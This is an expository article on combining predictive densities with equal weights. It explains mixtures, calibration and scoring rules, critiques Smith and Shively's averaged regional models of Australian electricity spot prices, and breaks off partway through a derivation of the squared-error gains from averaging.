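# Combining region-specific predictive densities with equal weights: what the average gains and what it hides

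## Predictive densities, mixtures and how forecasts are scored

A forecast of tomorrow's electricity price can be a single number, such as 60 dollars, or a probability distribution over all possible prices. Gneiting and Katzfuss (2014), in *Probabilistic Forecasting*, call the distribution a probabilistic forecast. Forecasters often have several such distributions for the same quantity, from different models or experts, but need a single one to act on. They commonly average the distributions with equal weights. Michael Smith and Thomas Shively did this in 2018 with five models of the Australian electricity market, one for each supply region.

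### What a predictive density contains

The future quantity is $Y$, and the information behind the forecast is $I$. The area under the predictive density $f(y \mid I)$ between any two values is the probability that $Y$ will lie between them. The cumulative distribution $F(y \mid I)$ is the probability that $Y$ will be at most $y$.

In an invented example, two models forecast the price of electricity in one city tomorrow evening, in dollars per megawatt-hour. Model A takes as known how much power the north will supply, and its predictive density is normal with mean 50 and standard deviation 10. Model B takes supply in the south as known, and its density is normal with mean 80 and standard deviation 20. A model's conditioning information is what it takes as known.

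The usual summaries come from the density or from $F$. The mean is the average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities. The quantile at level $p$ is the value at which $F$ reaches $p$, and the median is the quantile at level one half. For model A the 10% and 90% quantiles are 37.2 and 62.8, and the range between them is a central 80% interval. The probability of an event is the area under the density over the values where the event occurs. The probability of a price above 70 is 2.3% under model A and 69.1% under model B.

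Two predictive densities can differ this much without either model having made a mistake. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) give an example in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*. Each day a number $\mu$ is drawn from $N(0,1)$, the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is then drawn from $N(\mu,1)$. A forecaster who sees $\mu$ issues $N(\mu,1)$. A "climatological" forecaster, who knows only the long-run record, issues $N(0,2)$ every day. Each states the correct distribution given what they know, and the second has an extra unit of variance because that forecaster does not see $\mu$. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, call such a forecast ideal relative to its information set, meaning the forecaster's data, expertise, theories and assumptions.

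### The linear pool and the equal-weight mixture

Suppose there are $K$ predictive densities to combine, the components. The linear pool is their weighted average:

$$f_{\text{pool}}(y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k f_k(y \mid I_k), \qquad F_{\text{pool}}(y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k F_k(y \mid I_k),$$

with weights $w_k \ge 0$ that sum to one, so that the result is again a proper density. The equal-weight mixture sets every $w_k$ to $1/K$. It needs no estimation, and *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand* (2026) still treats it as the standard benchmark. Nothing in the formula merges the information. Model A's half of the mixture still rests on northern supply alone.

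Event probabilities average directly, so the mixture of A and B gives a price above 70 a chance of 35.7%. Means average too, and the mixture's mean is 65. Variances do not. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, give the formula, in which $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k^2$ are the components' means and variances and $\bar\mu$ is the mean of the pool:

$$\sigma_{\text{pool}}^2=\sum_k w_k\sigma_k^2+\sum_k w_k(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^2 .$$

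The last term is the disagreement between the components. Here the average variance is 250 and the disagreement adds 225, so the mixture has a variance of 475 and a standard deviation of 21.8, which is larger than that of either model alone.

Quantiles take more work, because the forecaster has to find the value $q$ at which $F_{\text{pool}}(q)=p$. In the example, a price of 60 is one standard deviation above model A's mean and one below model B's, so the two cumulative probabilities are 0.841 and 0.159, which average 0.5. The mixture's median is therefore 60, while the average of the two medians is 65. The gap is larger at the 90% level, where the components' quantiles are 62.8 and 105.6, which average 84.2, but the mixture's quantile is 96.8. Model A puts almost no probability above 96.8, so model B must have about 20% of its probability there for the mixture to have 10%. Most mixtures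 have no simple formula for their quantiles, but because $F_{\text{pool}}$ never decreases, a computer can find $q$ by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it.

| | Model A | Model B | Equal-weight mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 50 | 80 | 65 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 20 | 21.8 |
| Median | 50 | 80 | 60 |
| Central 80% interval | 37.2 to 62.8 | 54.4 to 105.6 | 40.7 to 96.8 |
| Chance of a price above 70 | 2.3% | 69.1% | 35.7% |

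A forecaster can avoid the algebra by simulating draws from the equal-weight mixture. For each draw, the forecaster picks one of the $K$ components at random, each with probability $1/K$, and draws a value from that component alone. The probability that this value is at or below $y$ is $\frac1K\sum_k F_k(y)$, which is the mixture's cumulative distribution. After 10,000 draws, the forecaster can sort the values from lowest to highest and take the 9,000th as an estimate of the 90% quantile, or calculate the share above 70. *Mixture distributions for probabilistic forecasts of disease outbreaks* (2023) describes tools in R that take a table of components and weights, simulate draws from the mixture, and also return its density and quantiles.

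Averaging one draw from each component does not produce a draw from the mixture. If the draws from A and B are independent, their average is normally distributed with mean 65 and standard deviation 11.2, about half the mixture's spread. The average is a value halfway between two prices, whereas the mixture describes a single price that comes from either A or B.

### Origins

Wang and colleagues trace the linear pool at least to Stone in 1961. Stone considered a group that must make one decision and agrees on how good each result would be, but whose members hold different probabilities. He proposed averaging their densities with chosen weights and taking the action with the highest expected utility under the average; equal weights made the rule democratic. Work on combining single-number forecasts usually starts with Bates and Granger's *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969). Clemen writes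 in *Combining forecasts* (1989) that many consider it the seminal article. Bates and Granger combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using past errors to set the weights, and found that the composite could have a lower mean squared error than either original. They objected to discarding the worse forecast because it nearly always contains some independent information. It may use variables that the other forecast leaves out, or it may assume a different relationship between the same variables, though in the latter case they noted that a combination does not necessarily beat the better forecast.

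### Calibration, dispersion and sharpness

Checking a predictive distribution takes many cases, because one outcome cannot show it to be right or wrong the way it can for a single-number forecast. A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, over 1,000 evenings, about 100 prices should fall below the 10% quantiles of the forecasts.

The standard check uses the probability integral transform, or PIT, which is the forecast's cumulative probability at the value that occurred, $F(y)$. If the price turns out to be 70, model A's PIT is 0.977 and model B's is 0.309. Over many cases, a calibrated forecaster's PIT values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so a histogram of 1,000 values in ten bins should have about 100 in each. If the cases are independent, chance alone typically moves each count by about ten, so small bumps are weak evidence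 of miscalibration.

A U-shaped histogram means that the densities are too narrow, so outcomes land in the tails too often. A hump in the middle means that the densities are too wide, and a downward slope from left to right means that the forecasts run too high. Gneiting and Ranjan measure dispersion by the variance of the PIT, which is $1/12$ (about 0.083) for a uniform distribution. A forecast is underdispersed if the variance is above $1/12$ and overdispersed if it is below. In their example, the outcome is $X$ plus standard normal noise, and the forecast is normal around the known $X$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. The PIT variance is 0.111 for $\sigma=0.75$, 0.083 for $\sigma=1$ and 0.064 for $\sigma=1.25$.

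A PIT variance of $1/12$ does not prove calibration. A PIT that took only the values 0.211 and 0.789, equally often, would have that variance but a histogram with two spikes instead of a flat one.

Sharpness is how concentrated a density is, regardless of the outcome. Model A's 80% interval is 25.6 dollars wide and model B's is 51.3, so A is sharper. Dispersion depends on the outcomes as well as the forecasts. Gneiting and colleagues set the goal as maximizing sharpness subject to calibration, and their simulation shows why the PIT alone is too weak a test. Over 10,000 cases, the forecaster who sees $\mu$ and the climatological forecaster both produced essentially flat histograms, although the 80% interval was 2.6 units wide for the first and 3.6 for the second. An "unfocused" forecaster, who issues an equal-weight mixture of the correct density and a copy shifted up or down by one unit at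 random, also produced an essentially flat histogram.

*Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) defines a stricter standard, auto-calibration, which requires that among all the cases in which a forecaster issues a particular distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. The unfocused forecaster fails this test and the climatological one passes, since $N(0,2)$ is the long-run distribution of the outcomes. Auto-calibration is hard to check except for yes-or-no events, because a forecaster may never issue the same density twice. Most applied work therefore relies on the PIT, even though some poor forecasts also produce the flat histogram that a good forecast must have.

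### The log score and the CRPS

A scoring rule turns a predictive density and an outcome into one number, which forecasters average over many cases to compare methods. A rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the distribution they believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) review proper rules in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. Two of these rules recur throughout the work on combining densities.

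The log score, which dates to Good in 1952, is $\log f(y)$, the logarithm of the density at the value that occurred. At a price of 70, models A and B have densities of 0.0054 and 0.0176, so their log scores are −5.22 and −4.04. Higher scores are better here, but much of the recent literature, including Waghmare and Ziegel, uses $-\log f(y)$, for which lower is better.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which Matheson and Winkler introduced in 1976, compares the whole cumulative distribution with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome:

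$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int \big(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}\big)^2dx=\mathrm{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{E}|X-X'| .$$

A lower score is better. $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast, so the first term measures distance from the outcome and the second subtracts part of the forecast's own spread. The score is in the units of the outcome, and for a single-number forecast it equals the absolute error. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2017), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, give exact formulas for normal densities and for mixtures of them. At a price of 70, the formulas give scores of 14.5 dollars for model A and 6.6 dollars for model B.

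| Price that occurs | Log score: A | B | Mixture | CRPS: A | B | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | −3.72 | −4.41 | −4.01 | 6.0 | 12.0 | 5.3 |
| 70 | −5.22 | −4.04 | −4.47 | 14.5 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| 110 | −21.22 | −5.04 | −5.73 | 54.4 | 19.9 | 33.4 |

The two rules can disagree. At a price of 60, the log score ranks model A above the mixture because A's density is higher at that point, while the CRPS ranks the mixture first because it also accounts for how the probability is spread on either side of the outcome. In the bottom row, the price of 110 is six standard deviations above model A's mean. For a normal density, the log score's penalty grows with the square of that distance, whereas the CRPS grows roughly in proportion to it. One such evening can therefore decide a comparison by average log score. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules may rank imperfect forecasts differently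 even with unlimited data.

Both scores distinguish between the two forecasters, although the PIT does not. The forecaster who sees $\mu$ has an expected log score of −1.42 and an expected CRPS of 0.56, while the climatological forecaster has −1.77 and 0.80.

### Which single number to report

Forecast users often still want a single number, and the best one depends on how they will measure the error. The mean of the predictive density minimises expected squared error, and the median minimises expected absolute error. The two coincide for a symmetric density, but the mixture of A and B is skewed to the right, with a mean of 65 and a median of 60. Reporting the mean gives an expected squared error of 475, against 500 for the median. The expected absolute error is 17.9 for the mean and 17.5 for the median.

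A mismatch between the summary a forecaster reports and the error measure can even put an uninformed forecaster ahead of an informed one. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset. A "statistician" knew the process and reported the true conditional mean each day, while a "pessimist" always reported 0.05. The statistician had the lower squared error, 5.07 to 7.61, but the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97. The asset's distribution is strongly skewed, with a median less than half its mean, and a forecaster who knew the process and reported the median had an absolute error of 0.86. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) accordingly recommends that whoever sets a forecasting task name either the error measure or the summary they want before forecasts are submitted.

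## A case study: five regional models of Australian electricity prices

Smith and Shively (2018), in *Econometric Modeling of Regional Electricity Spot Prices in the Australian Market*, jointly forecast prices for the five regions of the Australian National Electricity Market. They built five models, each of which gives a predictive density for all five prices. Each model takes as known how much power a different region will generate, such as Victoria in one and Queensland in another. The forecast is the equal-weight mixture of the five densities. Smith and Shively tested their forecasts on past prices, but they did not design the test to measure what the averaging contributes.

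### The market in 2010 and 2011

The market opened in December 1998, and Tasmania joined in 2005 as the fifth region. The regions follow state borders, and each has its own price. A day ahead, generators submit bids that state how much power they will supply in each half-hour and at what price. The market operator, AEMO, ranks the bids from cheapest to most expensive and runs as many generators as it needs to meet demand. The most expensive bid it accepts sets the price for everyone. AEMO repeats this every five minutes and averages six of these prices to get the half-hourly spot price.

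Most consumers pay fixed tariffs, so demand hardly reacts to the spot price, and at the time nobody could store electricity economically. When the cheap generators reach capacity, the price jumps to the next generator's offer. Market rules kept prices between −1,000 and 10,000 Australian dollars per megawatt-hour, and the upper limit rose to 12,500 on 1 July 2010. Prices can fall below zero when the owner of a coal plant would rather pay to keep it running than bear the cost of reducing its output.

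Smith and Shively used 17,808 half-hours of data, from 7 February 2010 to 13 February 2011. Peak hours in the table run from 9:00 to 20:00.

| Region | Generating capacity (GW) | Mean peak price ($/MWh) | Mean off-peak price ($/MWh) | Half-hours above $500 | Half-hours below $0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | 17.3 | 53.77 | 24.40 | 46 | 6 |
| Queensland | 13.1 | 42.44 | 19.18 | 38 | 39 |
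| Victoria | 11.2 | 45.28 | 21.41 | 32 | 14 |
| South Australia | 4.8 | 60.16 | 21.55 | 37 | 149 |
| Tasmania | 3.0 | 35.79 | 26.70 | 27 | 65 |

Prices exceeded 500 dollars in at most 0.3% of half-hours in any region, but the highest price, in Tasmania, was 12,400 dollars.

Six high-voltage interconnectors joined the regions in a chain. Two ran between Queensland and New South Wales, one between New South Wales and Victoria, two between Victoria and South Australia, and one between Victoria and Tasmania. AEMO sends power along them to bring regional prices as close together as transmission costs allow, but once a line is full, the prices on either side can move further apart. Most trade went one way. The larger line out of Queensland, which had the lowest prices on the mainland, carried an average of 736 megawatt-hours to New South Wales and 3 back.

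The market has changed since then. Vorrath (2026), in *Australia's first transmission loop between three states set to "fundamentally change" flow of electricity*, reported in October that the loop had begun operating, so the regions no longer form a simple chain. The price cap rose to 23,200 dollars in July 2026, according to the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC). The Australian Energy Regulator's *Wholesale electricity market performance report 2026* describes batteries starting to replace gas and hydro as the plant that sets the evening price, and counts 73 million changes to bids in 2025, up from 5.4 million in 2020. Smith and Shively's estimates describe a market that ran mainly on coal and gas, and their forecast errors are a poor guide to the errors to expect today, but their way of combining densities does not depend on those conditions.

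### Three price equilibria

The models start from an economic theory of trade between regions, which Smith and Shively adapt from DeVany and Walls (1999). In an invented example, generators in region $i$ can produce one more megawatt-hour for 30 dollars, and sending it to region $j$ costs another 5, so it arrives at a cost of 35. The theory allows three situations:

- Power flows from $i$ to $j$ and the connection has room to spare. The price in $j$ is then exactly 35 dollars, since any gap would lead to more trade or less.
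- No power flows, because the price in $j$ is below 35. Large coal plants in $j$ may be running at a low price because turning them down is expensive.
- The connection is full and the price in $j$ is above 35. Region $j$ has to meet the rest of its demand from its own, dearer plant, and this is where price spikes come from.

In symbols, $S_i(b_i)$ is the marginal cost of supply in region $i$ when it generates $b_i$, $C_{ij}(Q_{ij})$ is the cost of sending the flow $Q_{ij}$ to region $j$, $\bar Q_{ij}$ is the capacity and $p_j$ is the price in $j$:

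$$S_i(b_i)+C_{ij}(Q_{ij})\;\begin{cases}=p_j & \text{if } 0<Q_{ij}<\bar Q_{ij}\\ \ge p_j & \text{if } Q_{ij}=0\\ \le p_j & \text{if } Q_{ij}=\bar Q_{ij}\end{cases}$$

Nobody can estimate these conditions directly. Power from Queensland reaches Victoria through New South Wales, and the data include the flow on each line but not the power's origin or destination. Physics as well as prices determines how power spreads through the network, and the capacity available to one pair of regions depends on what other pairs are sending over the same lines. Smith and Shively therefore use the theory as a template for a statistical model.

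### Twenty-five regressions

The statistical model replaces the unobservable flow between two regions with the observed flows on the lines that join them directly. For supply region $i$ and price region $j$ at time $t$, the regression is

$$y_{j,t}=S_i(b_{i,t})+\sum_{a\in E_{ij}}c_a(v_{a,t})+\varepsilon_{i,j,t}.$$

Here $b_{i,t}$ is the power that region $i$ generates, $E_{ij}$ is the set of direct lines from $i$ to $j$, $v_{a,t}$ is the flow on line $a$, and $\varepsilon_{i,j,t}$ is the error. The outcome $y$ is the logarithm of the price plus 1,001 dollars, a sum that stays positive even when the price is at its floor. At ordinary prices, $y$ is almost linear in the price, and a change of 0.01 in $y$ corresponds to a price change of about 10 dollars.

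Five supply regions and five price regions give 25 regressions, many of which contain very little information. In 17 of them, generation in region $i$ is the only explanatory variable. These are the five that relate a region's price to its own supply and the 12 that pair regions with no direct line between them. The Tasmanian model's regression for the Queensland price, for example, depends on Tasmanian generation alone, although Tasmania is at the other end of the chain and has less than a quarter of Queensland's capacity. If this regression predicts anything, a likely reason is that Tasmania generates more when demand is high everywhere.

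Smith and Shively require the functions $S_i$ and $c_a$ never to decrease, since more supply or more flow should not lower the cost of the next unit. Each function is otherwise flexible, made of quadratic pieces that can bend at 25 points. Their Bayesian method gives each coefficient a prior probability of 0.8 of being exactly zero, which discourages needless bends, and then averages over many curves that are plausible given the data. In theory each region has a single supply curve, but each of the five regressions estimates that curve separately, and Smith and Shively plot the average of the five estimates.

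### A three-part distribution for the errors

Even after the regression has accounted for supply and flows, prices are usually close to their expected level and occasionally very far from it. Smith and Shively describe the error with a mixture of three normal distributions, one for each equilibrium:

$$\varepsilon_{i,j,t}\sim\sum_{l=1}^{3}\omega_{i,j,l}\,N(\alpha_{i,j,l},\sigma_{i,j,l}^2).$$

The first part is the baseline. The second must have a lower mean and a larger standard deviation, to represent times when plants keep running at low or negative prices. The third must have a higher mean and a larger standard deviation, to represent full transmission lines and price spikes.

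In the Victorian supply model, the baseline for Victoria's own price has a weight of 93.3%. At the lowest level of supply, it is centred on about 19 dollars, with a standard deviation of about 6. The second part has a weight of 6.3%, the same centre and a standard deviation of about 34 dollars. The spike part has a weight of only 0.4% but is centred on roughly 1,090 dollars.

The estimates only partly match the theory. In the Victorian model's regressions for New South Wales, Queensland and Victoria, the mean of the second part equals the baseline mean to three decimal places, and for Tasmania it is only 0.001 lower, so this part captures extra volatility rather than the low prices that motivated it. For South Australia, the second part is the extreme one, with a weight of 0.8% and a standard deviation more than 200 times the baseline's, while the third is fairly mild. The three parts make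 the error distribution flexible, but a forecaster could not safely use them to infer which equilibrium the market was in.

The weights $\omega$, which Smith and Shively estimate from data, describe how often different conditions occur inside one regression. They are unrelated to the ensemble's equal weights, which apply to whole models.

### Linking regions and half-hours

The errors from different regions tend to move together, and a high error in one half-hour tends to precede another. Smith and Shively capture both patterns with a Gaussian copula. A copula joins separate distributions into one joint distribution without changing any of them, so the price of each region keeps its own skewed, heavy-tailed shape. A forecast takes four steps:

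1. Convert each past error to its PIT under its own distribution.
2. Convert the PIT to the standard normal value with the same cumulative probability.
3. Fit a vector autoregression to these normal values, a model in which the five values in each half-hour depend linearly on all five at earlier times, and simulate it forward.
4. Reverse the first two steps to turn each simulated value into an error, and add the regression's expected log price.

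The earlier times in step 3 are the previous three or four half-hours, and the same half-hour one, two, three and seven days before. Smith and Shively compared 35 combinations of lags and chose among them using the Bayesian information criterion, which balances fit against the number of parameters. They chose almost the same lags for all five supply regions.

For some of the 25 regressions, the PITs from the three-part error distribution were far from uniform. Smith and Shively corrected for this by replacing the fitted distribution with one based on the observed ranks of the errors. This correction makes the PIT histogram flat on the data used for fitting, however good or bad the model is, so only a test on later prices could show whether the forecasts are calibrated on new data.

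The copula captures dependence that lasts for days. In the Victorian model, Victorian errors almost a week apart still have a Kendall's tau of 0.5, on a rank-based scale where 0 means no association and 1 means perfect agreement. For Queensland the figure is 0.29. To see how a disturbance spreads, Smith and Shively added 200 dollars to Victorian prices for two hours early one morning in May 2010 and recomputed the forecasts. The mean of the predictive density for Victoria rose by 869 dollars in the next half-hour and was still 519 dollars higher a day later. The mean can rise by more than the shock because the shock makes extreme prices more likely, and a small increase in the probability of a price of several thousand dollars raises the mean substantially.

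### Five densities for the same five prices

Each of the five models is named after one region but gives a joint predictive density for the prices in all five, given supply in its own region and the flows on the interconnectors. The Victorian model, for example, predicts all five prices given Victorian supply and those flows. Every region's price therefore has five predictive densities, which the ensemble averages.

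Let $\mathbf y_{T+h}$ be the five log prices $h$ periods after the forecast date $T$, $\mathcal F_T$ the information available at $T$, and $\mathbf v_{T+h}$ the future flows. If $f_i$ is the density from supply region $i$ and $\boldsymbol\mu_i$ its mean, the ensemble density and its mean are

$$f_{\text{pool}}(\mathbf y_{T+h})=\frac15\sum_{i=1}^{5}f_i(\mathbf y_{T+h}\mid\mathcal F_T,\mathbf v_{T+h},b_{i,T+h}),\qquad \bar{\boldsymbol\mu}=\frac15\sum_{i=1}^{5}\boldsymbol\mu_i .$$

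All five components use the same price history and list of flows, though each regression includes only the flows on its own direct lines. Only $b_{i,T+h}$, the future supply in one region, is specific to one component. The ensemble never conditions prices on high supply in Victoria and low supply in Queensland at the same time, because no component includes both values.

Smith and Shively set each weight to 1/5 "for simplicity" and mention that there are other ways to choose the weights. The economic theory gives no reason for equal weights. Tasmania has about 6% of the market's generating capacity and New South Wales has 35%, yet their models count equally in the forecast of every price.

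Because the components are joint densities, each simulated draw from the ensemble has to take all five prices from the same component. Drawing the New South Wales price from one model and the Victorian price from another would lose the dependence that the copula models. Averaging the densities also adds some dependence. Suppose that one component puts the expected prices in both states 10 dollars above the ensemble mean, another puts both 10 dollars below it, and the other three match it. The ensemble then has an extra covariance of $(100+100)/5=40$ between the two prices, even if they are independent within every component.

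### Supply and flows, known or forecast

The formula needs future supply and flows, and Smith and Shively give two versions. The first uses the values that actually occurred. Smith and Shively argue that AEMO probably has accurate forecasts of these values, but that other market participants generally do not.

The second version forecasts the flows by imitating AEMO's own objective of bringing prices together. For each component and each future hour, a computer searches for the flows that minimise

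$$D=\sum_{l<j}\delta_{lj}\,\lvert\mu_{i,j}-\mu_{i,l}\rvert ,$$

where $\mu_{i,j}$ is the expected log price in region $j$ under supply model $i$. The sum covers the ten pairs of regions, and the weight $\delta_{lj}$ is proportional to the combined demand of the two regions, so a price gap between New South Wales and Victoria matters more than one between South Australia and Tasmania. No flow may exceed the largest one observed on that line, and a line cannot carry power in both directions at once. Supply then follows from an accounting identity: a region generates what it consumes plus what it exports, minus what it imports, with an adjustment for losses.

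The search runs separately for each of the five components, so it can produce five different sets of flows for the same hour, at most one of which can be right. The components use different information about supply in both versions, but their flows can differ only in the second.

The second version is also only partly a forecast. In the test, Smith and Shively used the actual future demand and transmission losses, reasoning that the system operator usually has forecasts of both. They forecast only the flows and the supply that follows from them.

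### The forecasting test

The test used 100 forecast dates, from 24 October 2010 to 31 January 2011. The data for fitting grew by a day with each date, and the models forecast hourly prices for the following week. Smith and Shively switched from half-hourly to hourly data to save computing time and reported that the fitted models were very similar for both.

The case study compares six methods. Two are simple benchmarks: the price at the same hour on the last observed day, and the average price at that hour over all the data so far. The other four combine the parts of the model in different ways.

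| Method | Regressions on supply and flows | Copula | Average over five supply models | Future supply and flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last day's price | no | no | no | not used |
| Hourly average | no | no | no | not used |
| Copula alone | no | yes | no | not used |
| Averaged regressions | yes | no | yes | known |
| Copula ensemble, known flows | yes | yes | yes | known |
| Copula ensemble, forecast flows | yes | yes | yes | forecast from actual demand |

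The copula alone is one joint model of the five prices that uses the observed distribution of each price instead of the regressions. The averaged regressions use the expected log price from each supply model and ignore recent prices.

Smith and Shively measured accuracy by the mean absolute error of the demand-weighted log price. For every hour, they averaged the five log prices with weights proportional to regional demand, did the same with the five forecasts, and took the absolute difference. The table gives the errors multiplied by 100, as they reported them, so an error of 1 corresponds to about 10 dollars at ordinary prices. Bold marks the lowest error in each row.

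| Horizon | Last day's price | Hourly average | Averaged regressions | Copula alone | Copula ensemble, known flows | Copula ensemble, forecast flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.067 | 1.304 | 1.186 | **0.737** | 0.792 | 0.848 |
| 4 to 6 hours | 1.066 | 1.305 | 1.186 | **0.983** | 1.051 | 1.126 |
| 13 to 24 hours | **1.107** | 1.513 | 1.379 | 1.157 | 1.226 | 1.321 |
| Day 2 | 1.503 | 1.604 | 1.457 | **1.407** | 1.456 | 1.556 |
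| Day 3 | 1.732 | 1.698 | **1.538** | 1.553 | 1.632 | 1.736 |
| Day 5 | 1.892 | 1.808 | **1.639** | **1.639** | 1.794 | 1.912 |
| Day 7 | 1.989 | 1.805 | **1.636** | 1.753 | 2.010 | 2.144 |

At every horizon, the copula alone had a lower error than the copula ensemble with known flows. The ensemble's error was 7% higher one hour ahead, a difference of about 60 cents, and 15% higher on day seven, a difference of almost 3 dollars. The ensemble had the higher error even though it used the actual future supply and flows, while the copula alone used only past prices. Using forecast flows instead of actual ones raised the ensemble's error by a further 6% to 8%, depending on the horizon.

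From day three onward, the averaged regressions had the lowest error, apart from the tie on day five. Smith and Shively take this as a sign that structural information about supply could be valuable at long horizons. But the comparison favours the regressions because they use the actual amount of power generated in each region, which a forecaster would not know a week ahead. None of the six methods averages regressions that use forecast supply, so the table does not show how much of the advantage comes from the economic structure and how much from knowing future supply.

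The simple benchmarks did better than Smith and Shively suggest when they write that the statistical methods dominate them "in most circumstances". The last day's price had the lowest error of all six methods at horizons of 13 to 24 hours, a range that matters in a market where bids are due a day ahead. On days six and seven, the copula ensemble with known flows had a higher error than the plain hourly average.

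### How much a few days of spikes can matter

The error of the averaged regressions rises from 1.186 at one hour to 1.636 on day seven, most likely because the longer horizons cover slightly different dates. One-hour forecasts stop at the end of January 2011, whereas week-ahead forecasts run into the first week of February. The forecast for a given hour should be nearly the same whether it is made an hour or a week before, because this method does not use recent prices.

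By a rough calculation, the errors on those extra days must have been unusually large. The method's average error is about 1.28 over the whole of day one and 0.35 higher by day seven. If six new days replaced six old ones among 100, the new days must have had errors about 6 higher on average, or some 60 dollars in every hour. Price spikes would produce errors of that size. When a region with 30% of demand has a price of 10,000 dollars and the forecast was 40 dollars, the error for that hour is about 70, as much as 70 ordinary hours combined.

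The comparison within each row is still fair, because all six methods forecast the same hours. But the ranking at long horizons may depend heavily on how each method performed on a few extreme days. The 16,800 hourly forecasts of each price overlap heavily and cover only about 106 days, all between late October and early February. For the first forecasts, the fitting data included only three weeks of summer. Smith and Shively give no standard errors for the averages, so a reader cannot tell whether a difference such as 1.538 against 1.553 would hold in another summer.

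### What the comparisons leave open about averaging

No two methods in the test differ only in whether they average. Unlike the copula alone, the copula ensemble adds the regressions, uses future supply and flows, and averages five models. Any of these differences could have raised its error. For instance, the regressions may have fitted summer conditions badly, and averaging may have limited the resulting error. Equally, one or two of the supply models may have forecast well, and averaging them with the others may have lost some of that accuracy. The averaged regressions and the copula ensemble both use weights of 1/5, so comparing them can help assess the copula but not the weights.

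Smith and Shively's main results do not compare the ensemble with each of its five components. The absolute error of an average forecast can never exceed the average of the separate absolute errors, so the ensemble did at least as well, on average, as a supply model picked at random. It is unknown whether it did better than the best of the five, or better than a component that a forecaster could have picked in advance. A sixth model that took supply in all five regions as known would also have been a useful comparison, because it would have combined the information that the ensemble keeps in separate models.

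The demand-weighted price also hides some errors. If a forecast is 10 dollars too high in New South Wales and 10 dollars too low in a region with equal demand, the errors cancel and the method scores as if it were perfect. This matters because the models are meant to explain why regional prices differ. The article's supplement partly fills this gap. According to Smith and Shively, it gives the corresponding errors for each region's price and for very high prices (those above the 95th percentile). But these results are broken down by the region whose price is forecast, and a test of the averaging would need a breakdown by supply region. The abstract of Smith and Shively's final article in *Energy Economics* mentions only that the price forecasts compare favourably with some benchmarks.

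### A mean judged by absolute error

The ensemble's point forecast is its mean, but the accuracy measure is absolute error, which the median minimises. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* calls this pairing incoherent, because a forecaster who knew the measure would have reported the median. The mismatch would be harmless if the densities were symmetric, but Smith and Shively note that even the logarithms of these prices are skewed to the right.

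The fitted error distributions show roughly how large the problem is. In the Victorian supply model, at the lowest level of supply, Victoria's own price has a median of about 19 dollars and a mean of about 28. The mean of the log price, converted back to dollars, is about 22. In the units of the table, the mean log price is above the median by 0.29 for Victoria, 0.31 for Queensland and 0.44 for New South Wales. These gaps are larger than the differences between the copula alone and the copula ensemble, which are 0.055 at one hour and 0.257 on day seven.

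Reporting medians would not lower every error by that much, and it might help some methods more than others, which could change the ranking. After a price shock, the copula makes the upper tail heavier and raises the mean for days, so reporting means may especially increase the errors of a method that relies on it. This might explain some of the copula ensemble's poor results at long horizons, but the published errors are not detailed enough to check.

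### The densities themselves

Smith and Shively built an elaborate density forecast but tested only its mean. They acknowledge this twice and name the accuracy of the densities as a subject for further work. The test includes no log scores, CRPS values or PIT histograms for new data, so it doesn't show whether the ensemble was calibrated, too wide or too narrow. For a generator or retailer planning for price spikes, the probability of a price above 500 dollars may matter more than the mean.

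The test could not distinguish the mixture from other ways of combining the same five densities. Instead of averaging the probabilities, a forecaster could average the five medians, the five 90% quantiles and so on. For any one region, the combined density would have a different shape but the same mean, because the mean of a distribution is the average of its quantiles over all levels. Both rules would therefore have produced identical errors in every row of the table. *Deep Distributional Time Series Models and the Probabilistic Forecasting of Intraday Electricity Prices* (Klein, Smith and Nott, 2020) later scored full densities for the same five regions, but it used different models and did not revisit the ensemble of supply regions.

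## What theory says averaging gains in accuracy and calibration

Smith and Shively's test could not isolate the effect of averaging, but part of that effect can be derived mathematically. Under squared error, the CRPS and the log score, a linear pool scores at least as well as its components do on average for every outcome, though it can do worse than the best component. Averaging also tends to widen the forecast, which improves calibration if the components are much too narrow and harms it if they are already calibrated.

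### Squared error

Let $\mu_k$ be the mean of component $k$, $\bar\mu$ the mean of the pool and $y$ the outcome. The error of component $k$ has two parts, $y-\mu_k=(y-\bar\mu)+(\bar\mu-\mu_k)$. Squaring both sides and averaging with the weights gives

$$\sum_k w_k(y-\mu_k)^2=(y-\bar\mu)^2+2(y-\bar\mu)\sum_k w_k(\bar\mu-\mu_k)+\sum_k w_k(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^2 .$$

The middle term is zero because the weighted deviations from a weighted mean cancel. The last term is the disagreement, $D$, so

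$$(y-\bar\mu)^2=\sum_k w_k(y-\mu_k)^2-D .$$

The squared error of the averaged mean is the average squared error minus the disagreement. Knüppel and Krüger (2021), in *Forecast uncertainty, disagreement, and the linear pool*, credit the equal-weight version to Engle in 1983 and add that the social scientist Scott Page calls it the "prediction diversity theorem".

Models A and B from the earlier example have means of 50 and 80 dollars, so with equal weights the pool's mean is 65 and $D$ is 225. If the price turns out to be 70, the models' squared errors are 400 and 100, which average 250, and the pool's is 25. If the price is 110, the models' average squared error is 2,250 and the pool's is 2,025. The gain over the models' average is 225 both times, and a forecaster could have calculated it before the price was known. In the second case, model B alone has a squared error of 900, which is lower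 than the pool's.

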